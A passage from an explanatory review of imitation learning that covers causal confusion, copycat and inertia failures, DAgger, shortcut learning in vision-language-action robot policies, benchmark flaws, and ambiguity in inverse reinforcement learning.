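The other way is to let the policies act and compare their total rewards. This requires no further help from the expert, but someone has to be able to score the attempts, and failures have to be tolerable.

In both cases, the program avoids testing every subset by assuming that a subset's score is a constant plus a weight for each feature it includes. It updates the weights by linear regression as results come in, tries promising subsets more often, and finally keeps the features with positive weights. This makes the search fast, but the formula can't represent a feature that helps only in combination with another.

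In MountainCar and Hopper, trial runs identified the correct features and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of attempts. For the Atari games, the researchers first used another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers. In Pong and UpNDown, the policy found through trial runs did as well as one trained on compressed screens without the digit. Trial runs also helped in Enduro. In Pong, the method kept the ball and paddles and discarded the digit.

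Asking the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games. The researchers think this is because agreeing with the expert is an imperfect guide to getting a high score. The method also needs reasonably separate features. When the researchers replaced MountainCar's three features with mixtures of all three, the score fell from −137 to −145 with trial runs and from −140 to −165 with expert questions.

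### Asking the expert about the learner's own mistakes

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", is an older remedy that doesn't try to identify the right features. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell introduced it in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010). The current policy acts, and the expert labels each situation it reaches with the correct action. The program adds these examples to the earlier ones, trains a new policy on the whole set, and repeats the process.

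DAgger would soon reveal the flaw in the brake-light rule. The program drives towards a pedestrian with the light off, and the expert labels many frames in a row "brake". The light no longer predicts the right action, so the next policy has to use something else.

DAgger also limits how errors build up. Suppose a policy chooses the wrong action with probability ε at each of T steps. With behavioural cloning, one mistake tends to lead to more, so the expected number of errors can be as high as T²ε. DAgger trains the policy on the situations it actually reaches, and if its error rate there is ε, it makes about Tε errors. For a drive of 1,000 steps and an error rate of 0.1%, that is about one error with DAgger and up to 1,000 with cloning.

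The drawback is how much work the expert has to do. De Haan and colleagues found that DAgger needed hundreds of labels in MountainCar and tens of thousands in Hopper to match their method, which used far fewer. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues add in *Feedback in Imitation Learning* (2021) that labelling is hard for people because they have to choose precise commands quickly without controlling the vehicle. Someone would also have to let a half-trained program drive towards pedestrians, at least in a simulator.

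### Cars that stay stopped and robots that repeat themselves

A driving program can make the same mistake without a brake light if it is given its own speed, which it usually needs. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019) call this the inertia problem in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*. A car waiting at a red light is stationary in hundreds of frames and starts moving in only one. The program learns that a stationary car stays stationary, and sometimes doesn't set off again.

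The researchers trained programs on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of simulated driving. With more training data, a larger share of test drives failed because the car stood still. In most conditions, 10 hours gave the best results overall. More hours of ordinary driving mostly add more of the same situations, including waiting.

To reduce the problem, they trained the network both to drive and to estimate the car's speed from the image. This encourages it to use visual clues about how fast the car should be going, such as free space ahead or the state of a traffic light, and to rely less on the speedometer. In a new town with new weather, the success rate rose from 66% to 90% on empty roads and from 13% to 24% in dense traffic, but only from 54% to 56% in regular traffic. Some cars still failed to move.

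Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, studied a more general version, which they call the copycat problem. They expect it when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the previous action from what it observes. They trained policies for six simulated robots using only joint positions. A single observation doesn't show how fast a joint is moving, so the policies received two consecutive observations, from which they could also work out the previous action.

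The researchers checked for copying by trying to predict each action from the nine before it. The learner's actions were easier to predict than the expert's in all six tasks, and for Hopper the prediction error was about an eighth as large. One walking robot fell because its right knee stayed straight when it should have bent, and some copies of a running robot never started moving.

Their remedy trains two networks against each other. The first learns the task, while the second, an adversary, learns to predict the previous action from the first network's internal features. The first network also learns to prevent this. Removing all information about the previous action would also remove information needed to predict the next action, which is usually similar. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so the first network only has to remove information about the previous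 action that the next action doesn't already provide. The method also penalizes the first network for passing on information it doesn't need. The table shows average scores for three of the robots.

| | Hopper | Walker2D | HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning, one observation | 275 | 363 | −38 |
| Cloning, two observations | 293 | 592 | 820 |
| Feature subsets, 100 trials | 145 | 474 | 714 |
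| Adversary | 1,086 | 1,296 | 1,250 |
| DAgger, 100 expert labels | 978 | 701 | 1,080 |
| DAgger, 1,000 expert labels | 1,120 | 2,170 | 1,270 |
| Expert | 1,780 | 2,428 | 1,336 |

The second observation helped in five of the six tasks, including these three, so a policy can benefit from extra information and still misuse it. An engineer who looked only for a drop in performance would have missed the copying.

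The feature-subset method did worse than ordinary cloning with two observations. Wen and colleagues think it failed to separate the features properly. Their own method doesn't need to separate them, but only because they specified in advance which information to remove. It did not significantly improve policies that learned from images.

Hopper also shows how misleading prediction error can be. With the adversary but without the further penalty, the policy's error in predicting the expert's next action was more than ten times that of ordinary cloning, yet its score rose from 293 to 683.

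*Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning* (2021) treats "copycat", "inertia" and "causal confusion" as three names for the same problem. The problem persists, although newer policies may handle the past badly in a different way. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that diffusion policies, which produce a movement by gradually removing noise from a random one, tend to lose the connection between past and future actions. It proposed training them to predict past actions too. *BPP* (2026) reports that this helps only in some tasks, and that adding history still often makes robots perform worse. It gives the policy a few important past frames instead of all of them.

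### Confused about causes, or short of examples?

Spencer and colleagues think the problem is distribution shift that the policy causes through its own actions, rather than causal confusion. The policy's mistakes change the feature it relies on, which leads to further mistakes. De Haan and colleagues treat the previous state and action as a confounder, meaning a common cause of two things that makes them look as if one affects the other. But Spencer and colleagues point out that the learner can observe the previous state and action.

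The brake-light example supports them to some extent. The recordings include all four combinations of pedestrian or no pedestrian ahead and light on or off. The light is still off when the driver starts to brake for a pedestrian, and still on when the pedestrian has gone and the driver stops braking. A policy that fits every frame must therefore follow the pedestrian. A policy can end up with the light rule only because fitting 99.7% of the frames looks good enough. The robot that located the cup by the bowl was in a worse position, because no demonstration contradicted the wrong rule.

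Cloning should succeed if the learner can observe everything relevant, has unlimited data covering every situation, and uses a policy flexible enough to represent the expert's behaviour. Spencer and colleagues found that plain cloning from 25 demonstrations did well on common benchmarks. It scored −107.8 in MountainCar, where the expert scored −99.6, and 3,258 in Hopper, where the expert scored 3,554. They also repeated earlier experiments in which cloning had done badly, including those of de Haan and colleagues, and report reasonable results with better optimisation and different types of model.

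This is good evidence that the benchmarks exaggerated the problem, but we can infer less from it about real driving. Spencer and colleagues themselves call the benchmarks too easy, because the benchmarks don't produce the runaway errors that engineers see in practice. More data made the inertia problem worse, presumably because the extra hours contained too few of the moments that matter.

They also accept that more recordings would not help if there were a hidden common cause. For example, if the driver brakes because of a siren and the program has no microphone, the siren causes both the braking and the light, but the program can observe only the light. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) models the brake-light example this way, with the hazard on the road as the hidden cause.

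The diagnosis affects which remedy to try. Spencer and colleagues propose running the policy in a simulator to see which situations it gets into, and giving more weight to demonstrations of those situations. In the example, the driver faces a pedestrian with the light off in one frame out of 600. If the program spends a tenth of its time in that situation, those frames get 60 times their usual weight, which heavily penalizes the light rule. The expert doesn't have to label anything new, but must have been in such situations at least occasionally. If not, Spencer and colleagues agree that the program needs something like DAgger. They couldn't show on the benchmarks how much their method helps, because plain cloning left too little to improve.

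### Using gaze to find what matters

Where a driver looks may show what the driver is responding to, without anyone asking. In *GABRIL*, Banayeeanzade, Bahrani and colleagues (2025) recorded where people looked while they played 15 Atari games and drove in a simulator. They turned each gaze point into a blurred spot on the image and added fainter spots for where the person had just looked or was about to look. Training penalises the network for predicting the wrong action and for being most active in parts of the image where the person wasn't looking. Once trained, the network doesn't need an eye tracker.

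Using gaze data raised scores by an average of 27.1% over ordinary cloning in games with the previous action displayed on the screen. Without that display, the gain was 13.0%. In the driving simulator, the gain was 8.2% on familiar routes and 8.5% on new ones. Tests in two games suggested that gaze data for a fifth of the recordings would be enough to help.

Gaze didn't solve the problem completely. In the game *Demon Attack*, cloning scored 734 normally and 263 with the previous action on the screen, and gaze raised the second score only to 437. People also look at things that don't affect their decisions, so a driver who checks the speedometer may direct the network to the brake light beside it. Banayeeanzade and colleagues note that their method isn't designed for the copycat problem, where the misleading information lies in the sequence of frames rather than in one part of the image.

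### Testing features on a robot

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied the feature-subset method to a simulated robot that passes a red cube from one arm to the other (*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*). Six other cubes, which played no part in the task, stood in fixed places in every demonstration. When the researchers removed them, a standard policy's success rate fell from 89% to 23%. With the feature-subset method, the robot succeeded 96% of the time with the extra cubes and 82% without them.

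The search may explain only part of the improvement. A policy using a randomly chosen subset of features succeeded 48% of the time without the extra cubes, twice as often as the standard policy, so training with features missing at random probably helped too. The network also had 153,600 image features, so trial runs could test only a tiny fraction of the possible subsets.

Varying the training scenes worked even better. When the demonstrations contained one to six extra cubes in varying positions and colours, a standard policy succeeded 91% of the time in scenes with no extra cubes. When the demonstrations always contained six, varying their positions and colours raised the success rate only to 34%. The designer therefore had to choose the right thing to vary, which here was the number of cubes.

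Trial runs have a similar limitation. They soon expose a driving program that relies on the brake light, because its bad driving breaks the link between the light and the right action. But a robot arm's bad movements don't make the other cubes disappear, so a policy that depends on those cubes can score well if they are still there in the trial runs.

*Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) instead uses the experimenter's control over how each demonstration begins. For the car, this could mean starting some recordings with the brake light already on. The method uses such changes to decide which features to hide from the policy, and needs neither rewards nor further questions to the expert. In two simple simulated tasks, the resulting policy did nearly as well as one from which the researchers had removed the misleading features by hand.

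Each of these remedies suits particular cases. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) reports a similar shortcut that arose while a robot was being trained from corrections. It lists the inertia and copycat problems alongside policies that depend on the camera angle, and notes that nobody has shown that a fix for one works for another.

Programs that look for the cause of a failure can be misled too. In the bookshelf experiment, the researchers also tried a method that learns to tell failed attempts from successful ones. According to *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies*, the method appeared to attribute the failures to the stacked book, which was present when they happened, instead of the white background that caused them.

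## Robot policies that follow the camera angle or replay a familiar task

The robot that passed cubes from arm to arm came to depend on six extra cubes because they stood in the same places in every demonstration. In a much larger collection, recorded by many laboratories with different robots, tables and cameras, almost every incidental feature varies somewhere. But even a large number of such demonstrations doesn't settle what is essential, because a feature can vary across the whole collection and still coincide with a particular task in each part of it.

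Engineers use such collections to train vision-language-action models, robot policies that take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. They usually start with a vision-language model, a network that has already learned from images and text, and train it further on demonstrations. In many recent designs, a second network called the action expert turns the first one's output into movements. Engineers hope the robot can use the vision-language model's broad knowledge of words and objects to carry out instructions that no demonstration covered.

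The robot training is still behavioural cloning, though, so if the image alone predicts the demonstrator's next movement, the policy can lower its loss without using the instruction. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *APT* that each demonstration contains many images but only one instruction, so the data vary far more in what the robot sees than in what people tell it.

### One camera angle for each task

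Open X-Embodiment pools more than a million recorded demonstrations from many laboratories. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) examined 27 of its sub-datasets, a selection that developers had used to train several well-known policies. Most of the 27 contain fewer than ten different tasks. The rest contain far more, for a total of 182,158, but only 165 tasks appear in more than one sub-dataset. The images within each sub-dataset also vary little, because changing the scene and the camera position between recordings is hard.

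In a simulator, the researchers told three policies trained on this pool to put a spoon on a towel, a task from one of the sub-datasets. All three consistently picked up a Coke can instead, a task from another sub-dataset.

The pool is so large that it is hard to tell what the policies were relying on, so the researchers built a small dataset with a known flaw. They filmed a robot arm with two cameras. Twenty demonstrations showed it putting a tissue bag on a plate, always from the left camera, and twenty showed it putting a snack bag on the plate, always from the right. Both bags were on the table every time. They then fine-tuned π0, a vision-language-action model from Physical Intelligence, on these demonstrations. When they asked for the snack bag but gave the policy the left camera's view, the robot put the tissue bag on the plate.

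The left camera always went with the tissue bag, so the policy could get every recording right by recognising the camera angle. As with the coffee cup and the bowl, no demonstration contradicted the wrong rule.

### How pooling creates a shortcut

Suppose two laboratories each record several tasks from several viewpoints, and within each laboratory's data the viewpoint doesn't depend on the task. If the laboratories have no tasks or viewpoints in common, the viewpoint in the pooled data still identifies the laboratory, which narrows down the task.

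Xing and colleagues express the strength of this link as a number between 0 and 1. They start with mutual information, which measures in bits how much one feature reveals about another. For two sub-datasets of equal size with nothing in common, it is always exactly 1 bit, because the viewpoint answers a single yes-or-no question: is this the first sub-dataset? They divide this by the average entropy of the two features in the pool. Entropy measures how uncertain a value is beforehand. It is 0 bits if only one value is possible, 1 bit for two equally likely values and 2 bits for four. Each feature's entropy in the pool is its average entropy within the two sub-datasets, plus 1 bit for the choice between them. The link then simplifies to

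4 / (C + 4)

where C is the sum of four entropies: those of the tasks and the viewpoints in the first sub-dataset, and the same two in the second.

With one task and one viewpoint in each sub-dataset, as in the bag experiment, C is 0 and the link is 1. With four equally likely tasks and four equally likely viewpoints in each sub-dataset, every entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link is 4/12, or one third.

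In the second case, the viewpoint still provides a full bit of information, but it is less useful. A policy that used only the viewpoint would have to guess among four tasks and would be right a quarter of the time. To do better, it has to use the instruction.

Overlap between the sub-datasets reduces the mutual information itself. Suppose the two laboratories with one task each also record a shared third task, which makes up half of each sub-dataset. The viewpoint then carries only half a bit of information about the task, and the link falls from 1 to 0.4.

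The paper also gives a general upper limit for the link between task and viewpoint when sub-datasets overlap. The limit can't be right as it stands, because it counts a task or viewpoint as shared even if it hardly ever occurs in one of the sub-datasets. Suppose two sub-datasets contain the same two tasks and the same two viewpoints, but 99% of the first shows task C and 99% of it comes from viewpoint A, while the second has the same proportions of task D and viewpoint B. The formula gives a limit of zero, yet a policy could still guess the task from the viewpoint 98% of the time. A handful of shared recordings may therefore not be enough to break the link.

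### Breaking the link

To test this account, Xing and colleagues used LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm. The arm had to put a bowl on a plate, and the tasks differed in where the bowl started. One sub-dataset paired some starting positions with one range of camera angles, and the other paired different positions with another range. The researchers then tested the policies with the pairings reversed.

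Policies relied less on the shortcut when each sub-dataset covered a wider range of camera angles and when the two ranges were closer together. This was true of all three policies tested, including π0, which had already been trained on a large amount of robot data. The policies first stopped doing the wrong task and only later, with still more variety, began to succeed at the right one. More starting positions also helped, except for a policy that took no instructions and so had nothing to indicate which features mattered. The angles were deliberately chosen around the point where the behaviour changes, so the results show the direction of each factor's effect, but not how common such shortcuts are in practice.

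More variety can also make things worse. When the researchers went from two viewpoints to ten by giving each of ten tasks its own, they in effect split two sub-datasets into ten, and one policy's success with the pairings reversed fell to zero.

They then tried two remedies on the real arm. One was to add demonstrations of a third task, putting paper in a basket, filmed from both cameras. The other was to use an image-generating program to show each existing recording as the other camera would have seen it. People watched videos of the trials and scored each trial 1 if the robot clearly did the wrong task, 0.5 if its behaviour was ambiguous, such as reaching between two objects, and 0 if it tried to do the right task.

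| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success with cameras reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Two tasks, one camera each | 0.6 | 20% |
| With a third task from both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| With generated views from the other camera | 0.15 | 55% |

Adding the third task removed the shortcut, even though the demonstrations still never showed the snack bag task from the left camera. The policy now had to use the instruction to identify the paper task, and once it did, it evidently used the instruction to choose between the bags as well. The new data made the right generalisation easier to learn but did not rule out the wrong one, since the rule "from the left, move the tissue bag unless asked for the paper" also fits all of these demonstrations.

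In another test, the researchers filmed a banana from one camera on a yellow tablecloth and a watermelon from the other camera without the cloth. A program then cut out each fruit and pasted it into the other's scene. Policies trained on the edited images followed instructions better, in simulation and on the real arm. But Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* that too large a share of artificial data can make training unstable, so they choose the share by analysing the mixture before training.

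### The same data, different shortcuts

The data alone doesn't decide what a policy relies on, because policies trained on the same recordings don't all take the same shortcut. Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) found this in *When Listening Becomes Easier* when they repeated the viewpoint test with seven models. SmolVLA never took the shortcut, although it is much smaller than π0. When the researchers replaced SmolVLA's vision-language model with the one from π0, it took the shortcut more than any of the other variants. A vision-language model with better average scores on general benchmarks also led to frequent shortcuts.

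A model's inductive bias therefore matters as well as its data, and its performance on general tasks doesn't reveal that bias. Gerigk and colleagues found that the image shifts the model's internal state towards the wrong task in the early layers. The instruction corrects this in the later layers of some models but barely does so in others.

Gerigk and colleagues use a remedy similar to the adversary that hid a robot's previous action in the copycat experiments. An extra network learns to predict the task from the image features, while the visual part of the policy learns to make that prediction harder. This keeps the image features changing, so the instruction becomes a more reliable guide to the task. They report that this often eliminated the shortcut, in simulation and on real robots.

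### Changes that need a new action

A policy that follows the camera angle ignores its instruction. Chen, Hou and colleagues (*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, 2026) studied policies that respond to the instruction but still carry out the wrong task.

A tester can make two kinds of change to a task. After a nuisance change, such as rewording the instruction or changing the colour of the bowl, the old action still works. A counterfactual change, such as swapping the bowl and the plate or naming another object in the instruction, requires a different action. A policy that replays what it learned will pass the first kind of test and fail the second.

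LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the LIBERO tasks, includes both kinds. Chen and colleagues used it to test Physical Intelligence's π0.5 and Nvidia's GR00T-N1.7, in versions already fine-tuned on LIBERO. These are the average success rates over its four groups of tasks:

| | No change | Reworded | New appearance | Positions swapped | New target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 87% | 27% | 26% |
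| GR00T-N1.7 | 93% | 92% | 77% | 1% | 20% |

An average over all four kinds of change would have given π0.5 a score of 59% and hidden the difference between them.

To find out what the policy was doing when it failed, the researchers ran 381 trials of π0.5 with specific changes, and a person compared each video with the tasks in the training data. The robot did the original task in 200 trials, did a different task from its training in 59, and combined pieces of familiar tasks in 5. These three outcomes account for 69% of the trials. In another 27%, the robot did what the change required, or nearly so, and 4% looked like aimless failure. A second person labelled 117 of the videos and agreed in 91% of them on whether the robot was following a familiar behaviour. The 69% is a cautious figure because the old behaviour could still be right in 90 of the trials. Without those trials, it rises to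 87%.

In a typical case, a robot asked to put a plate on the cabinet smoothly puts the bowl there instead, as it did in training. When the researchers changed only the verb in one group of tasks, the robot did the original task in 27 of 33 trials. *PerturBot* (Liu, Sima and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pattern, in which a familiar noun triggers the action that went with it in training.

The policy still responded to language. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once, it switched to another familiar task in 21 of 30 trials. It also adjusted its movements. If the target moved by 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. In nine trials, the researchers put a different object where the target usually stood and moved that object by 10 cm. The arm followed the wrong object to its new position every time.

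Chen and colleagues call this failure instruction-action binding. The policy uses the instruction to select a familiar routine and vision to adjust it to small changes in the scene, but it doesn't combine the two to determine what the task now requires. Like the robot with the books, it generalizes both too broadly and too narrowly. It applies a routine where it no longer works, and it fails to apply what it learned about an object when that object is somewhere else.

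### Looking inside the model

If an instruction triggers the wrong routine, this should be detectable in the model's internal state. Chen and colleagues examined 45 trials in which π0.5 did a familiar task other than the one instructed. They compared the state that the action expert receives with the states produced by ten training instructions in the same scene. In 34 trials, the closest match was the instruction for the task the robot had done. Comparing only the words of the instructions identified that task in 22 trials.

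A match like this might accompany the behaviour without causing it, so while the robot worked on one task, they also kept replacing its internal state with one from the start of another task. The arm ended up nearer the other task's object in 109 of 200 trials, compared with none of 200 without the replacement. With GR00T-N1.7, this happened in 121 of 200 trials.

Neither model ever completed the other task. The replacement snapshot included an old image, so the arm was working without a current view of the table, and the experiment can't separate the effect of the instruction from that of the image. In a smaller test that kept the image fixed and replaced only the instruction's contribution, π0.5's next movements shifted towards the task in the new instruction.

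Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) took this further with six models in *Seeing Is Not Reaching*. In one test, they kept the scene the same but changed the instruction to name another object in it. OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA went where the scene's original task would have sent them, much like the policy that followed the camera angle. The π0 family, including π0.5, mostly went to where the newly named object had been during training, even though something else was there now. These two shortcuts look the same if a tester only swaps two objects and doesn't change the instruction. SmolVLA followed the scene even though it had resisted the viewpoint shortcut, so resistance to one shortcut doesn't guarantee resistance to another.

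π0.5 was a strange case. When an object moved, the part of the network that processes its name attended to the new position in the image, but the arm still usually went to the old one. Zhang and colleagues then blocked two routes by which the instruction can affect the movement. One runs through the image, where the name helps to locate the object. The other goes directly from the words to the action expert. Without either block, the arm reached the moved object in 29 of 200 trials. Blocking the route through the image reduced this to 0, and blocking the direct route raised it to 64.

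The model was therefore using the image, but the direct route overrode it. In the original scenes, blocking the direct route made almost no difference, and the arm still reached the object in 199 of 200 trials. Both routes lead the arm to the same place when nothing has moved, so ordinary tests can't reveal the conflict. Strengthening the route through the image and suppressing the direct one raised success with swapped objects from 16.6% to 40.8%, without further training.

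### One instruction, different actions

In these policies' training demonstrations, each instruction nearly always went with the same sort of movement. A policy that looks up a routine by its instruction fits such data as well as one that finds the object and reaches for it, and adding demonstrations of the same kind doesn't change that. When Chen and colleagues trained π0.5 on a quarter, half and all of the original LIBERO data, its success rate with swapped positions hardly changed in three groups of tasks and fell from 40% to 24% in the fourth. They used one training run for each amount, so the fall may be partly chance, but there was no sign that more data helped.

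Further training by trial and error, with rewards for success in the original scenes, didn't help either. The policy's scores on the counterfactual tests changed by less than 4 points. As with the extra cubes, trial runs can't reveal a shortcut in scenes where it still works.

The data lacked examples of the same instruction in scenes that call for different actions. To create them, Chen and colleagues mirrored the objects' positions and the path of the robot's hand in simulation, replayed the movement in the new scene, and kept the recording if the task succeeded. They also trained on each original and its mirrored counterpart in the same step, so that the policy always had to fit both.

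With swapped positions, average success rose from 36% to 59%. The mirrored recordings alone brought it to 56%, and training on matched pairs added the other 3 percentage points. With a new target, which the mirrored scenes don't cover directly, the average rose from 21% to 28%.

In their first attempt, the researchers mirrored each scene from front to back in the group of tasks that involve picking up different objects, and success in the unchanged scenes dropped from 94% to 24%. From the camera's position, this mirroring left the most noticeable objects in much the same parts of the image. The policy got two nearly identical views with the same instruction but two different correct actions, so it couldn't tell which action to take. Mirroring from left to right, or shifting the objects as well, kept success in the unchanged scenes above 90%. A useful pair of demonstrations therefore needs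 to differ in what the robot can see as well as in the action. In these early runs, the better mirrorings still did little to improve success with swapped positions. The large gains came when the researchers trained on all four groups of tasks together.

They also tested the idea on a UR5e, an industrial robot arm that had to pick up one of four objects and put it in a box. Every policy learned from 400 demonstrations. For the standard policy, all 400 used one table layout. For the other two, people recorded 100 in that layout and 100 in each of three mirrored versions.

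| | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| One layout | 40 of 40 | 3 of 40 |
| Four layouts | 37 of 40 | 30 of 40 |
| Four layouts, trained in pairs | 37 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

None of the four layouts included the new positions. A policy trained on 100 demonstrations in a single layout did about as badly as the one trained on 400, so the extra 300 barely helped with the new positions. This is also why an expert teacher of the EPFL robot would have moved the bucket between demonstrations.

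Sometimes suitable pairs already exist. In CALVIN, another simulated benchmark, people give the same instructions in rooms where the drawer and the switch are in different places. Pairing those recordings during training raised the share of runs in which the robot completed five tasks in a row from 58% to 76%, with no new demonstrations. Each version was trained only once.

Paired training teaches only the distinctions that the pairs contain. When an instruction named a new destination for a bowl, π0.5 put it in the old place in 29 of 30 trials before paired training and in only 3 afterward. But when the instruction named a different object to pick up, it still picked up the bowl, even after paired training. Every instruction in that group of tasks had mentioned the same black bowl, so the policy could choose the right object without using the word. Someone has to identify each distinction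 that matters and record examples of it. Chen and colleagues also tested only policies fine-tuned for particular tasks, so their results may not carry over to a general-purpose policy used without fine-tuning.

### Passing a test by not listening

Benchmark scores for following instructions can be misleading, sometimes because of a fault in the benchmark. LIBERO-PRO's published program took the instruction from a file name that still contained the original wording. Policies in the rewording test therefore never received the new wording, and policies in the new-target test received the old request but were scored on the new one. Chen and colleagues corrected this before running their tests. They report success rates of 11% to 53% for π0.5 with a new target, whereas Xu and colleagues report 0% or 1% in *APT*, depending on the group of tasks. The faulty file name may account for some of the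 difference.

The choice of rewordings matters too. *Grounded Semantic Re-Binding for Robust Instruction Generalization in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) reports results on LIBERO-Para, which rephrases ten tasks that all take place in the same scene, so a policy can't infer the task from the image.

| | Original wording | Reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Xiaomi-Robotics-0 | 98.8% | 76.0% |
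| π0.5 | 93.0% | 73.6% |
| VLA-Adapter | 98.2% | 46.8% |
| SmolVLA | 72.0% | 4.5% |

On the same ten tasks in LIBERO-PRO, with different rewordings, π0.5 had lost less than two points. VLA-Adapter could still identify the task from the new wording, but its action network handled slight differences in how the instruction was represented poorly. When Yin and Zhang replaced one internal feature with its counterpart from the original instruction, success in a set of trials rose from 60% to 96%.

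A policy that ignores its instruction will pass a rewording test if the scene alone shows what the task is. This seems to have happened in *Colosseum V2*, a benchmark by Morgan, Oh and colleagues (2026) with 28 simulated tasks for robots with one or two arms. They compared π0.5 with ACT, a smaller policy trained only on the benchmark's demonstrations. Rewording the instruction changed ACT's average success by less than 1%, while π0.5's fell by 19% with one arm and 24% with two. Elsewhere, the paper gives the two-arm drop as 63.6% and describes it as a relative change, so the 24% may be in percentage points. ACT also succeeded more often than π0.5 when nothing was changed, at 29.2% against 21.2% with one arm and 44.5% against 12.6% with two.

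ACT's success also hardly changed when the researchers removed the instruction, replaced it with random words, or substituted another task's instruction. They suspect that ACT ignores language, which would explain why these figures make it look like the better choice for a robot that has to cope with different ways of phrasing a request. The two-armed π0.5 lost 87.8% of its success when given another task's instruction, but a robot that followed that instruction would also fail at the original task.

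## Programs that infer the goal instead of copying the movements

A robot that puts the bowl on the cabinet when someone asks for the plate has learned a routine, but its policy doesn't represent the routine's goal. Researchers have long proposed imitators that instead infer what the demonstrator wanted and find their own way to achieve it. A robot that infers that the cup should end up on the saucer can still succeed after someone moves the saucer.

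### Movements, effects and goals

*Abstraction Levels for Robotic Imitation* (Lopes, Melo and colleagues, 2010) distinguishes three levels of imitation. A robot can copy the demonstrator's movements, reproduce their effects on objects, or infer the demonstrator's goal and pursue it.

Effects and goals are easiest to tell apart when a demonstration fails. Suppose a person tries to toss a block into a bin and misses. A robot that copies movements makes the same toss. A robot that copies effects puts the block on the floor beside the bin, and one that infers the goal puts it in the bin. Lopes and colleagues cite evidence that the purpose of an action influences what children and chimpanzees copy, even when the action fails.

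Sometimes the movement itself is the goal. In an experiment that Lopes and colleagues describe, three- to six-year-olds watched an adult reach across her body to touch a dot on a table. The children tended to touch the dot too, but not with the same hand. When the adult made the same movement without a dot, they tended to copy her choice of hand. Apparently they took touching the dot to be the goal when there was one. The humanoid robot that reached for a dot with its nearer arm did so only because its programmers had given the dot priority.

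### Working backwards from behaviour to a reward

In reinforcement learning, someone supplies a reward function, a formula that gives each situation a number. The program then learns by trial and error how to act so that its total reward is as high as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning instead starts with a person's behaviour and a model of the world, and looks for a reward function that the behaviour maximises. A robot can then use that function to plan in situations the person never demonstrated.

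A reward function is usually much shorter than a policy. It can be a single line, such as "one point if the block is in the bin", whereas a policy has to specify a movement for every position of the arm.

The model of the world lists the possible situations and actions, and the probability that each action leads from one situation to another. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, represents how patient the person is, so that a reward one step later counts γ times as much. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate their main theorem: a policy π is optimal for a reward R exactly when, for every action a,

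(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

P_π holds the probabilities of moving between situations under the observed policy, P_a holds those for always taking action a, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the person can expect from each situation by following the policy. The condition means that the person could never do better by choosing a different action once and then returning to the policy.

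People do not always choose the best action, so many methods assume that the probability of a demonstration is proportional to e raised to its total reward. Under this assumption, called noisy rationality, demonstrations with higher reward are more likely, but worse ones remain possible.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

If R is zero everywhere, the condition above becomes 0 ≥ 0, which holds whatever the person did. Any behaviour is optimal for someone who cares about nothing. Ng and Russell pointed out that infinitely many other rewards can fit the same behaviour.

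Some of this ambiguity is harmless. Doubling every reward, or adding five points to every situation, doesn't change any decision, and Amin and Singh compare it to counting in cents instead of dollars. A designer can also rule out a reward that is zero everywhere by assuming that the person wanted something. Ambiguity is a problem when several rewards fit the demonstrations equally well but favor different actions in other situations.

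Suppose a table has a red block 20 cm from a bin and a blue block 50 cm from it. In every demonstration, a person puts the red block in the bin. One possible reward gives a point when the red block is in the bin. Another gives a point when the block that started closest to the bin is in it. The person earns a point in every demonstration under either reward.

Either reward works better than copying the movement, because the robot can plan a way round a vase that blocks the usual path and still put the red block in the bin. But if someone swaps the blocks, a robot with the red-block reward will go to the red one, while a robot with the nearest-block reward will go to the blue one.

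A demonstration with the blocks swapped helps tell the two rewards apart, but more demonstrations with the original layout don't, just as they didn't with the cup and the bowl. Suppose the person picks each block with a probability proportional to e³ if it earns the point and to 1 if it doesn't. The chance of picking the block that earns the point is then e³/(e³ + 1), or 95%. If the person still picks the red block after the swap, that choice has a probability of 95% under one reward and 5% under the other, so it shifts the odds between them by a factor of 20.

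Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the person's actions beat the alternatives by the widest margin, and preferring rewards that are zero in most situations. That doesn't help here either, because the margin is one point in both cases.

### Watching the person in other situations

Amin and Singh propose that the learner choose the situations in which to observe. In their example, an agent, such as a mouse, always takes the shortest path through a maze to square x. Perhaps only x is rewarding, or perhaps square y, on the way to x, is too. An experimenter can find out by moving the walls. If the mouse goes to y when y is four steps away and x is eleven, y must be rewarding. With a discount factor of γ = 0.8, y is worth at least 0.8⁷ = 21% as much as x, if the mouse stays wherever it ends up.

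An experimenter who could redesign the world at will would need few experiments. For 100 squares, 21 worlds are enough to place every square's value to the mouse within 1% of the range. The experimenter first pairs up the squares and lets the mouse choose within every pair, which halves the number of candidates for the best square. Seven such worlds identify the best square, and seven more identify the worst. In the last seven, the mouse chooses in each remaining square between staying put and taking a gamble that leads to either the best square or the worst. The experimenter adjusts the odds of the gamble each time to narrow down that square's value.

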